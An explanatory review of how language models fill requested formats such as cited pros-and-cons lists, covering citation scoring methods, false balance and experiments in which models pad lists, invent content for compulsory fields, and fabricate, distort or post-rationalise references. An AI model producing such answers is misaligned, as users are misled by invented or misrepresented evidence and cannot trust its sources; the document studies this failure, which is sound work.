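# Plausible but unfaithful answers: how language models fill a requested format such as pros and cons with citations

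## What these answers look like and how they are scored

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. People often ask these models for a set format, commonly a list of pros and cons with a source for each point. If the user asks for three pros and three cons, the model will usually supply all six, each with a link or reference. Producing the requested format is usually called format compliance. A slot is any place in the format that the model must fill, such as the third con or its reference.

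An answer is plausible but unfaithful when it looks like the result of a search through the evidence but departs from that evidence in places a reader will not notice without opening the sources. A model can fill in a pro or con, with a citation, even when no evidence supports it. The cited source may be invented, may be a real page about something else, or may support only part of the sentence. Even if every source supports its claim, two columns of equal length can suggest that the evidence is balanced when it favours one side.

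Researchers have mostly studied the parts of this problem separately. The standard ways of scoring citations come from ordinary question answering, and the idea of false balance comes from the study of newspapers. Neither was made for a list of cited pros and cons, so applying them to one requires care.

### Writing with citations, from memory and after a search

A model without access to documents generates references as it does any other text. Training leaves it with statistical traces of many texts, but no catalogue in which to look them up. Where the pattern calls for a reference, the model produces a likely surname, year and title. These often form a real reference if the work is famous, but if the work is obscure or nobody has published on the claim, the result only looks like one. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that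 early versions of ChatGPT, which had no search component, commonly produced broken links and made-up titles and authors.

Retrieval means fetching documents, usually by web search, for the model to read before it answers. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), which introduced a benchmark called ALCE, uses the simplest version. The system searches a large collection for passages that match the question, numbers the best few, and gives them to the model with the question and an instruction to cite by number. Because the model only has to pick a number instead of composing a reference, it is much less likely to invent a source, but it can still attach a number to the wrong sentence.

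Commercial systems add steps. Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents, first predicts which retrieved documents are relevant and then which of those it should cite. It next writes an answer without citations, and finally one with them. Deep research tools search in many rounds and write a long report.

A system can also let the model answer from memory first and then look for a passage that resembles each sentence. ALCE compares this arrangement with giving the model the passages before it answers. On a set of factual questions with several possible answers, ChatGPT was nearly as accurate from memory as with five retrieved passages (38% of the expected short answers against 40%). But the passages attached afterwards fully supported only 27% of its statements, against 74% when it had read the passages first. On open "how" and "why" questions, the answers from memory covered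 more of the expected points (19% against 12%) but still had far worse citations. These percentages come from 2023 models and are out of date, but it is still true that a good answer can be poorly cited.

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Among the methods that draw on outside documents, 58% retrieve documents before writing, and 18% write first and attach sources later. Most of the rest rely on documents the user supplies. People using a commercial product can rarely tell which method produced a citation, because it looks the same either way.

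### How a cited item can fail

In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a conceptual paper on health information, Peng and Feng (2026) ask whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. In their view, a conventional display of citations often shows only whether the source exists, and not always reliably.

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. It is the best-known failure and the easiest to catch, since a search for the title turns up nothing. In some less clear-cut cases, the work is real but details in the citation are invented. *PaperAsk* (2025) tested whether chatbots could find the bibliographic entries of real research papers from their titles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash always returned exactly as many entries as requested, but with fabricated data in them. At ten papers per request,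 35% of its responses contained invented preprint identifiers that led to different papers.

A citation with a dead link may still name a real source. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cited the US Fifth National Climate Assessment, an authoritative source, at a government address that had gone offline some months earlier. A checker that only tests whether links open would not distinguish this citation from an invented one.

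Fabrication may also be the smaller part of the problem. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), on legal citations, separates fabrication from misrepresentation, in which the authority exists but does not support the proposition. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured a similar split in 5,140 citations to specific legal provisions by 15 models. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a provision that does not exist. Checking only whether the provision exists would have missed nearly all of the errors. Colombian law is a narrow field, and the proportions will differ elsewhere.

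An answer can misrepresent its sources to different degrees. In the most extreme case, the link works but the page is about something else. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests for this separately, checking first whether the link works, then whether the page covers the subject of the claim, and then whether it supports the facts. Pages often cover the subject but don't support the facts, so a quick glance at a source can easily miss the error.

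A citation is harder to judge when the source supports only part of the sentence. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence describing Macquarie Island as the most humid place in Australia, located in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania. The cited page supports the claim about humidity but doesn't mention the location. Three automatic checkers gave this citation inconsistent scores, and even the best checkers in the study had trouble recognising partial support.

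Distortion is a change to a real work's details or findings that makes it fit the request. Seo and colleagues grade it on a five-level scale:

- 5, supported: the source backs every claim in the sentence.
- 4, amplified: the source backs the claims, but the sentence drops a critical qualifier.
- 3, contradicted: the sentence turns a hedged claim into an unconditional one, or reverses it.
- 2, misattributed: the source offers only tangential evidence.
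- 1, fabricated: the source backs none of the claims.

On this scale, "fabricated" means that the source is real but doesn't contain the claim. Seo and colleagues count only levels 1 and 2 as failures, reasoning that at level 3 the source still contains the claim in some form. A sentence that reverses its source's meaning therefore passes. Their headline figure, that 30.6% of citations distort their sources, includes only citations with little or no support and leaves out some of what most people would call distortion.

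A source can also be real, on topic and supportive, and still be weak. The same study has a separate table that scores six types of publisher in each of ten subject areas. In medicine and law, a government body or a research paper gets the top score of 5, and a blog or forum gets 1. In programming, a forum gets 5 because working programmers settle questions there. For example, ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs. However, a careless trial in a journal scores as high as a careful one. *SourceBench* (2026) grades the individual web pages that AI answers cite and ignores the text of the answer.

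These faults do not tend to occur together. Seo and colleagues also scored whether a source's purpose suits the question (an advertisement cited for a factual answer, for example, does not). If the three faults were independent, about 0.42% of citations would show all three, and 0.42% did. A tool that checks for one fault will therefore miss most cases of the others.

In the last kind of failure, the model cites a good source that exists and supports the claim, but the model never used it. Readers can't detect this from the answer alone.

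### Citation support and citation faithfulness

Citation support means that the source backs the sentence that cites it, while citation faithfulness means that the model relied on that source when writing the sentence.

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference between supportive and faithful citations with a question about the capital of Germany. The model answers "Berlin" and has two documents it could cite, one that gives Berlin as the capital and one that praises its nightlife. If the model took the answer from the first document, a citation to that document is both supportive and faithful. If the model already had the answer and then looked for a document that agreed, the same citation is supportive but not faithful, although the printed answer is identical. If the model already had the answer and cited the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation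 is neither supportive nor faithful. Wallat and colleagues call answering first and finding a source later post-rationalisation, and their experiments suggest that it is common.

Under their formal definition, a citation is faithful if the document is among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. This definition makes support part of faithfulness. Treating the two separately is clearer for most purposes, because a model can also rely on a document and misread it.

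Papers use "faithful" and "unfaithful" inconsistently. The "faithfulness metrics" that Zhang and colleagues compare measure support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) likewise describes faithfulness failures as cases where the source does not back the content. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) instead call a citation "unfaithful" when the model did not use the cited source. A figure for "unfaithful citations" therefore means little unless the reader knows which sense the paper measured.

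Neither property makes the claim true. A sentence can report its source accurately and still be wrong because the source is wrong. *Citation Failure* (2025) similarly distinguishes a failed response, where the answer itself is invalid, from a failed citation.

### Citation recall, citation precision and F1

The standard scores come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), in which human raters audited four search products. Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences the products generated.

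Scoring starts by cutting the answer into sentences. Raters then set aside the few sentences that need no source, such as questions to the user or remarks by the system about itself. Everything else needs one, including the obvious; the authors' own example is "The Pope is Catholic". For each remaining sentence the raters decide whether its citations, taken together, support all of it. This gives the recall:

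Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need support

Recall alone is easy to game. An answer that cited every page on the web after every sentence would do very well. Precision therefore looks at the citations one at a time. Raters mark each as giving full, partial or no support to its sentence, and the formula is:

Citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that give full support. P is the number of partly supporting citations that count. These count only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none of them does so alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that lists better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol as benefits of cycling, with a source for each benefit. Each source supports half of the sentence and together they support all of it, so both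 count. If one source supported the whole sentence, the other, which supports only half, would not count. A lone citation that supports half of its sentence doesn't count either.

The two scores combine into their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ALCE automates the procedure by replacing the human rater with a smaller model trained to detect whether one text implies another. A citation scores zero if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations fully support the sentence without it. If all the citations together do not fully support the sentence, each of them scores zero. The ALCE paper acknowledges that this algorithm overlooks partial support.

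Papers also differ on which sentences a citation covers, so the same answer can receive different scores. Liu and colleagues count a citation only toward the sentence that contains it. Onweller and colleagues let a citation at the end of a passage cover all the preceding sentences that lack one. When a product marks its citations with inline numbers, Seo and colleagues use a window of two sentences around the marker. If each item in a list of pros and cons has three sentences and ends in one link, Liu and colleagues would treat the first two sentences as unsupported, while Onweller and colleagues would check the link against all three.

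Human raters are slow and expensive, so most recent work uses a language model to score the answers. How well these model judges agree with people depends on the task. On Seo and colleagues' five-level scale, agreement was high (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The Colombian study's judge agreed with a three-person legal team in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. However, *Citation Failure* cites earlier work in which the accuracy of automatic evaluators fell to around 50% on complex cases.

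### DeepTRACE: two matrices and a test for one-sidedness

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is an audit of search products and deep research tools, based on complaints users made in an earlier study. It splits an answer into statements and arranges the results in two grids, each with one row per statement and one column per source.

Each cell in the citation matrix holds 1 if the statement in that row cites the source in that column, and 0 if it does not. In the factual-support matrix, a cell holds 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites it there. A model judge fills in the factual-support matrix from the full text of each page. Its instructions distinguish full, partial and no support, but each cell records only yes or no. On 100 cases that people also checked, the judge's verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.62, which the paper describes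 as moderate.

Laying one grid over the other gives two scores:

Citation accuracy = cells with a 1 in both matrices ÷ cells with a 1 in the citation matrix

Citation thoroughness = cells with a 1 in both matrices ÷ cells with a 1 in the factual-support matrix

Accuracy is similar to citation precision, but each source is judged alone, so there is no equivalent of the cycling rule. Thoroughness measures how many of the available good citations the answer made. The audit also counts unsupported statements, which are relevant statements with an empty row in the factual-support matrix. This is more lenient than citation recall because a statement counts as supported if any listed source backs it, even if the answer cites that source only elsewhere.

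For debate questions there is one more test. The questions lean to one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and the judge sorts the answer's statements into those that agree with the question, those that disagree and those that do neither. Then:

One-sided answer = 0 if the answer contains both pro and con statements, 1 if it does not

A twenty-sentence answer passes this test if just one sentence dissents. Many products still failed because their answers only supported the view implied by the question. An explicit request for pros and cons removes that risk, and any answer that fills both columns passes.

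### False balance

An answer that passes the one-sided test can still mislead through false balance, which means presenting two sides as comparably supported when the evidence clearly favours one.

The idea comes from the study of journalism. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) analysed how four leading US newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. The reporters were following a respected professional rule to give both sides. According to ScienceBlog, Maxwell Boykoff concluded that by giving equal time to opposing views, the papers had significantly downplayed what scientists understood about the human role in warming. Such an article can misrepresent the science through the proportion of space it gives each view, even if every sentence is true.

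According to a 2011 article from the University of Colorado, the pro-and-con framework is meant to help citizens make informed decisions, but it fails when a reporter "balances" an expert who holds the mainstream view with a non-expert from the fringe. Boykoff's example is a 2009 CNN segment titled "Climate Change Battle". The host, Lou Dobbs, introduced two guests as among the best experts on climate change, and one of them was a founder of the Weather Channel.

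When a user asks a language model for three items on each side, the equal count alone is hardly a fault. It becomes false balance when one side has far stronger evidence and nothing in the answer indicates this. When the evidence has settled a question, an answer that gives only one side may be accurate, but the one-sided test would still mark it down. DeepTRACE states that it does not evaluate whether an answer is right.

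### A worked example

The following example and all its sources are invented. An office manager asks a model for three pros and three cons of buying standing desks, with sources. The model returns six one-sentence items with seven citations, lettered A to G here.

| Item | Claim | What the cited source contains | Full support for the claim? | Citations that earn credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro 1 | Staff spend less time sitting | A: a trial that measured less sitting. B: a page on keyboard layouts | Yes | 1 of 2 |
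| Pro 2 | Staff have less back pain and take fewer sick days | C: a survey that found less back pain and has no data on sick days | No, only part | 0 of 1 |
| Pro 3 | Staff finish tasks faster | D: a journal article that does not exist | No | 0 of 1 |
| Con 1 | The desks cost more than fixed ones | E: a price comparison in a consumer magazine | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Con 2 | Long standing strains the legs | F: a page on office lighting | No | 0 of 1 |
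| Con 3 | The desks break down sooner | G: the blog of a shop that sells fixed desks, which makes this claim | Yes | 1 of 1 |

Three of the six statements have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Source C doesn't count under the rule for partial support, because no other citation supports the half about sick days. That leaves three good citations out of seven, a precision of 43%. F1 is 2 × 0.43 × 0.50 ÷ (0.43 + 0.50), or 46%. ALCE's automatic rules give the same figures if its checker's judgments match those in the table.

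DeepTRACE's citation matrix for this answer has six rows, seven columns and seven 1s. If no source supports an item other than the one it is cited for, and the judge enters C as a 0, the factual-support matrix has three 1s and citation accuracy is again 3/7. Citation thoroughness is a perfect 3/3, even though half of the claims lack support, because the answer cited the few good sources it had. DeepTRACE excludes pages it cannot open from the calculations that need their text. If the invented article D had a dead link, its column would drop out and accuracy would rise to 3/6, so the made-up source would lower the score less than the real page about lighting.

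The answer is still complete in form, with six items, a citation for each, and both sides present, so it scores 0 on the one-sided test and passes. A reader who doesn't open the citations will see nothing wrong.

Suppose the model had instead left pro 3 and con 2 empty and written that it found no source for them. A system's remarks about itself need no support, so four statements and five citations would remain. Recall would be 3/4, precision 3/5 and F1 67%. This answer is more honest and gets a better citation score, but it doesn't deliver the format the manager asked for.

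Some faults, such as a weak source, don't affect any of these scores. If the shop's blog behind con 3 were replaced with a large independent study of desk repairs, recall, precision, F1 and both DeepTRACE scores would stay the same. The change would show up in Seo and colleagues' table of publishers, but that table is separate from these scores. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, concludes that no current benchmark covers the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to the reliability of the source.

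The answer and its scores also leave out the weight of the evidence. If twenty good trials favoured standing desks and the case against them rested on the price and one shop's blog, the manager would still see three items on each side, with the same scores as if the evidence were reversed. Repairing the citations would not help, because an answer with 100% recall and 100% precision can still present a false balance. Seo and colleagues' three measures do not cover this either, since each grades one citation at a time and the weight of evidence depends on all the research on a question.

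The scores also don't measure whether the model used its sources. The model may have drawn pro 1 from trial A, or it may have written pro 1 from memory, because people often make that point about standing desks, and then cited trial A because it fit. The sentence, the link and the score are the same in either case. To tell which happened, an experimenter has to change the contents of the documents and see whether the answer or its citations also change.

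## Experiments that put the requested format in conflict with the facts

In the standing-desk example, the model could either fill all six slots or leave the unsupported ones empty and break the format. Researchers have set up this conflict by giving a model a request that it cannot fully meet with true content and counting what it invents. No published experiment appears to have tested a request for pros and cons with a source for each, but existing experiments test parts of one, such as a required field, a minimum number of items or a reference that must meet a rule.

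### Earlier work on format and accuracy

Much of this research concerns structured output, in which a model writes its answer as data for another program to read, usually in a format called JSON. The template for that data, called a schema, lists the fields, limits what each may contain and marks which are required.

The first studies tested whether strict formats make models worse at problems that have answers. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on arithmetic problems, word puzzles and classification tasks, in free text and in several structured formats. Stricter formats generally lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks but sometimes raised it on classification, perhaps because they narrowed the possible answers. Part of the loss came from the order of the output. When GPT-3.5 Turbo used JSON for a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, it always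 gave its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not improve the answer.

Will Kurt of .txt disputed this in *Say What You Mean*. The company makes structured-output software, so it has an interest in the result. Kurt pointed out that the structured and free-text prompts differed, and that some of the structured ones left out information the model needed. When he reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with improved prompts, structured output did slightly better on all three.

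Later work suggests that both sides were partly right. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with software. In six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. The request had almost no effect on accuracy in three of the four closed models. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also found larger losses in weaker models, with a drop of 28 points for GPT-4o-mini and 12 for GPT-4o when they had to answer in JSON.

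All these questions had correct answers, so the studies measured mistakes, not whether models fill slots that should stay empty. They do show that a valid format guarantees little about the content. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models that followed the schema more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong.

### PhantomFill

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gives the model a social-media post with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text, and requires it to describe how people reacted. Any specific description is invented, because the input doesn't include what anyone wrote in reply.

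The post and the question stay the same while the answer format changes:

- In free text, the model writes two to four sentences and can simply point out that the replies are missing.
- In the second format, a schema gives every field an escape option, meaning an allowed way to leave a slot honestly empty. The model can enter "insufficient evidence" or a null value.
- In the third, the schema has compulsory fields and no escape option. The model must pick a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quote.

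Usman ran 40 trials for each model in each format, except that Claude Opus 4.8 had 53 in each of the two schema formats. A script scored the structured answers, and a model judge scored the prose. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model invented an answer.

| Model | Free text | Schema with escape option | Schema with compulsory fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
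| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |

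Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination, and GPT-5.5's results fit that conclusion well. The model invented a reaction in one of 40 free-text trials, never when the schema had an escape option, and every time when the fields were compulsory. It could evidently detect that the replies were missing, since its free-text answers pointed this out. Both schemas require structured data, so the rise from 0% to 100% must come mainly from removing the escape option.

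The evidence that the format caused models to invent answers comes mainly from GPT-5.5, with much less support from the other 12 models. Eight of the nine open-weight models already invented answers in 82% to 100% of free-text trials, so the format could add little. The average for all nine rose from 91% in free text to 100% with compulsory fields, and only Gemma 4 e4B had a large rise, from 65% to 100%. Sonnet invented answers slightly less often with a schema than without one. Ten of the 13 models always invented an answer when the fields were compulsory, but most of them would have done so anyway.

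Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. It invented answers in more than half of its free-text trials and in more than half of those with an escape option. When the fields were compulsory, it refused the schema in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not fill them honestly. Opus refused in 39 of its 53 trials. A program that expects JSON would treat such a reply as an error, but someone reading it in a chat window would probably find it more useful than a completed form.

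Usman tested the four closed models through coding tools, using Codex for GPT-5.5 and Claude Code for the others. These tools may add hidden instructions, which he argues would have reduced the measured effect. The models might still behave differently in an ordinary chat.

Software can also enforce a schema as the model writes, by blocking any text that would break the template. This makes a refusal in prose impossible. When Usman tested five open-weight models with an enforced schema, they invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials. Adding an escape option to the schema made no difference. In about 200 trials, no model used it for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Two models used it a total of 12 times for the level of controversy, a less important field. Usman takes this as a sign that the models avoided the option wherever using it would have meant giving up an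 answer. But the same models had invented answers in at least 82% of free-text trials, so the result shows that they rarely abstain, whatever the format. The test did not include GPT-5.5.

An explicit instruction did not reliably help either. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the free-text task, this instruction had cut the rate of invented sentiment from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it had no effect on four of the six models, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4's rate fell from 100% to 0% because it entered null in every field, and Opus avoided inventing sentiment with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials in this test, too few for a precise rate.

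### Closed choices and free text

A second version of the experiment used customer-support tickets that listed details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but had no transcript of the customer's call. The schema had fields for the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a representative quote. As before, GPT-5.5 invented answers in all 20 trials with compulsory fields, but in none of the 20 trials in free text or the 20 with an escape option.

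However, GPT-5.5 invented content far more often in some fields than in others. It invented a sentiment in all 20 trials, typically reporting that the customer was "frustrated". It invented complaints in 3 trials and never invented a quote, instead writing in the quote field that no quote was available. Usman's abstract describes the model as quoting "customers it never heard", which these trials contradict.

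Usman attributes the difference to what each field can hold. A sentiment field accepts only the words on its list, while a text field can hold a disclaimer. He groups lists with a minimum count with the fields that can't hold one, but GPT-5.5 filled the complaints list with invented content in just 3 of 20 trials, a rate much closer to the quote field's than to the sentiment field's. A list of text entries can apparently hold a disclaimer too.

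A con is also free text, so even if the user insists on three, the model can write "I found no well-supported third drawback" in the third slot and keep the list complete. The 100% figure therefore comes from a kind of slot that an ordinary list of pros and cons does not have. A closer equivalent would be a table with a required column for strength of evidence that allows only "strong" or "moderate".

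The three Claude models invented nothing about the customer in any format. With compulsory fields, Haiku and Sonnet refused in all 20 trials each, and Opus reported insufficient data in a small piece of valid JSON of its own design. When the ticket did include a transcript, all four closed models filled in every field correctly, so they were not refusing everything. However, Sonnet had invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials with the same kind of schema, so a model that is honest about one subject may not be honest about another. Usman suggests that safety training may treat attributing invented words to one person as worse than summarising a crowd.

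### Reference lists that have to meet a rule

Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, which made 250 records per model and setting. He chose topics such as diffusion models and federated learning, on which most of the well-known papers appeared at conferences. The models had no search tool and had to return JSON with the author, year, title, journal, volume, issue and pages. The prompt ended with an instruction to fill in all fields.

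Niimi ran each model with its reasoning setting high or medium, so that it worked through intermediate steps before answering, and again with reasoning off or at its minimum. Twenty students then looked up every record in Google Scholar. The errors fell into three groups:

- Rule-breaking: a real paper that is not a journal article. GPT-5.2 or Gemini would, for instance, correctly cite the Informer paper on forecasting as part of the proceedings of the AAAI conference.
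- Distortion: a real paper with details altered to fit the rule. The Autoformer paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference, became an article in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, with an invented volume, issue and page range.
- Fabrication: a paper that does not exist. One example was a review of privacy-preserving knowledge distillation, supposedly published in *IEEE Access* in 2020.

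| Share of 250 records (%) | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking | 74.8 | 13.2 | 66.0 | 26.0 |
| Distortion | 4.8 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| Fabrication | 8.0 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Real paper, accurate details | 56.0 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 49.2 |

The last row overlaps with the first because a conference paper can be described accurately and still break the rule. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, Niimi gives the fabrication rate as 8.8% in one place, but his counts (20 of 250) make it 8.0%. The rise to 10.8% is not statistically significant, but the doubling of Gemini's rate is.

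Reasoning mostly helped the models find what the user had asked for. Niimi interprets the results as reasoning replacing honest rule-breaking with errors that are harder to detect, but this accounts for a minority of the change. GPT-5.2's rule-breaking fell by about 62 percentage points, while distortion and fabrication together rose by about 9. Niimi's definitions keep these three groups of errors separate, so the remaining records must be real journal articles, some with small mistakes. Their share rose from about 12% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from about 21% to 49% for Gemini. Reasoning also raised the number of fully accurate records from GPT-5.2, although it lowered the number from Gemini.

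The added errors still matter because someone who looks up a distorted reference will find a real paper with the right title and authors, and may not check the journal. The fabricated records also fit the request well. Of the 57 that the models produced with reasoning on, 25 were survey papers, whose titles are easy to make up for any topic.

The prompt ruled out any explanation, so a model could not report that it knew only six suitable articles. It could express doubt only through a confidence score from 0 to 100. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models would have returned a shorter list if allowed to. It also had no version without the journal rule, so it measures the effect of reasoning under a strict rule, not the effect of the rule itself.

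In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) put 144 questions to four models without search, many in the form "What evidence supports...", and asked for a paragraph with exactly five references. They could match 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references and 23.5% of GPT-4o's to real works. When they also required the publication year to fall within a given window, these shares dropped to 11.9% and 1.9%. The models still gave about five references, and no more than 2.6% of any model's references fell outside the window.

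Some of that drop reflects what the models had learned in training, since all the windows ended in 2025 and models know the least about recent work. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found the same weakness in all ten models he tested. Requests for "recent and influential" references produced 19 points more fabrication than requests for "seminal and foundational" ones. His absolute rates are probably too high, because he counted near matches as fabricated and a check of 75 near matches found that 71 were real. Naser also asked the same questions without mentioning references, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation, though this doesn't show that those responses were more accurate. The request for sources leads the model to include citations, which it then fills in as best it can.

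In another condition, Zhao and colleagues asked for eight references, sorted under three or four approaches to the topic. Claude Sonnet did better than it had with five references, with 47.5% matched to real works, while Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. A longer list may not lower the match rate when the model has memorized enough real works to fill it. But the researchers changed the number and the structure together, so the result can't be attributed to the number alone. They also did not check whether the real works supported the claims.

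### Impossible requests that sound routine

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 coding requests that could not be satisfied, because they named software packages that do not exist or asked for something mathematically impossible. Of the responses, 54% contained code with no basis in reality and 31% were refusals. The models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses to similar requests that were possible.

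Differences among the 270 prompts explained 34% of the variation in results, while differences among the 17 models explained 15%. For 33 of the prompts, at least 16 models produced invented code. The two percentages depend partly on the mix of prompts, which ranged from obvious traps to very subtle ones. With a more uniform set, differences among models would have explained a larger share of the variation.

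The hard prompts differed from the easy ones mostly in looking more ordinary. The models accepted a misspelled package name 14% of the time, but they wrote code for a plausible, nonexistent JavaScript package 94% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, responded to one request involving such a package with installation commands, configuration options and a security tip.

Requests for an example "for our internal docs" also led to invented code more often than those that began "Quick question" (64% against 44%). The size of this gap is uncertain because each prompt had only one wording, so the two groups contained different tasks. Still, a request for three pros and three cons with sources resembles the routine requests for internal docs, since it assumes that three of each exist and doesn't look like a trick question.

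### Asking for more items than exist

Prompts that ask for a fixed number of items are the closest parallel to a quota of pros and cons. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) included more than 1,000 prompts that asked for more items than exist, such as "List 2 continents that contain the letter 'v'", when none do. These prompts told the model to write "no response" if it could not answer. The benchmark also included nearly 1,800 prompts that asked for academic references supporting inaccurate statements, such as that chloroquine can cure the coronavirus. On the tasks where a model should have declined, even the best of 14 models answered 29% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers did not vary the number of items requested for the same question, so they could not separate the effect of the number from ordinary gaps in the models' knowledge.

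In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) varied the minimum number of items a model was asked to list. They collected 558 real documents, such as emails, meeting transcripts, receipts and job advertisements, and established how many items of a given kind each one contained. They then told eight open-weight models to list all of those items, with a schema that set the minimum at one, three or five. The models could see the minimum, but no software enforced it.

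When the document held fewer items than the minimum, the models often added entries to reach it. The share of lists that were too long rose from 34.5% with no stated number to 55.4% with a minimum in the schema. Six of the eight models wrote longer lists when given a minimum, and the two smallest did not. The minimum had no effect on documents that already contained enough items, so the increase came from slots that the document could not fill.

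The models could usually fill the list without inventing anything. In one example, an email contained only one request, about how a colleague would divide his time, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request and filled the other two places with a sentence of explanation and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan", both taken from the email. About half of the entries the models added would pass a check that they appear word for word in the document.

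Barali and Paudel count a padded list as wrong, though the model could not follow the instruction to list all requests and also meet the schema's minimum length. A model that pads its list is arguably doing what the schema requires. Their main measurement, the change in the list's length, is valid whichever instruction should take priority.

Giving the number in words, as people who want pros and cons usually do, had a weaker effect. Asking for "up to" a certain number raised the share of lists that were too long from 34.5% to 42.7%, even though that wording allows fewer entries. Asking for "exactly" that number added an average of only 0.10 entries compared with "up to". The difference varied widely between models. Gemma 4 31B added 0.93 entries, while the two smallest models wrote shorter lists. In a separate test of Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers responded to lists that were too short with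 an error message, as some software does automatically, and the share of padded lists rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. Replying "you only gave me two cons" may have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test this.

Barali and Paudel also describe two earlier studies in which the prompt stated a number. Yang (2026) gave models passages by learners of English and told them how many errors to expect. When the stated number rose from two below the true count to two above it, four GPT and Claude models changed their own count by 82% to 94% of that difference, while Gemini models barely changed theirs. Ivgi and colleagues (2024) asked models for 25 facts where at most 10 existed. The models gave correct facts first, then invented ones, and finally repeated themselves.

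The experiment with schemas included no closed models, and GPT-5.5 invented 3 lists across 20 support tickets, which suggests that the strongest models may pad less. Requests in an email can also be counted, whereas arguments about a purchase or a policy have no fixed number. A determined writer can nearly always think of another con of standing desks, so a model that needs a third one will seldom have to write something false. It can use a trivial drawback or split one drawback into two.

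The usual citation scores would not detect this padding, since a page may in fact state that standing desks are harder to move. The padding would still contribute to false balance by giving the weaker side an extra item.

All the models in these experiments worked from memory or from a text the researchers supplied. A product with web search can find a real page for almost any third con, so it probably has less need to invent a source and more opportunity to post-rationalise.

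## Tests of whether the model used the source it cites

In the standing-desk example, the cited trial supports the claim that "staff spend less time sitting", whether the model used the trial or wrote the claim from memory and added the citation afterwards. The difference matters little to a reader who only wants to confirm that sentence. But if the model wrote the claim first, it would have written the same thing even if the trial had found no effect, so the agreement between claim and source is luck. The citation then doesn't show where the claim came from, and the trial's good reputation is no reason to trust the model's next claim. When listing pros and cons, a model that has already chosen a con needs to find only one page that supports it, and can ignore ten that don't.

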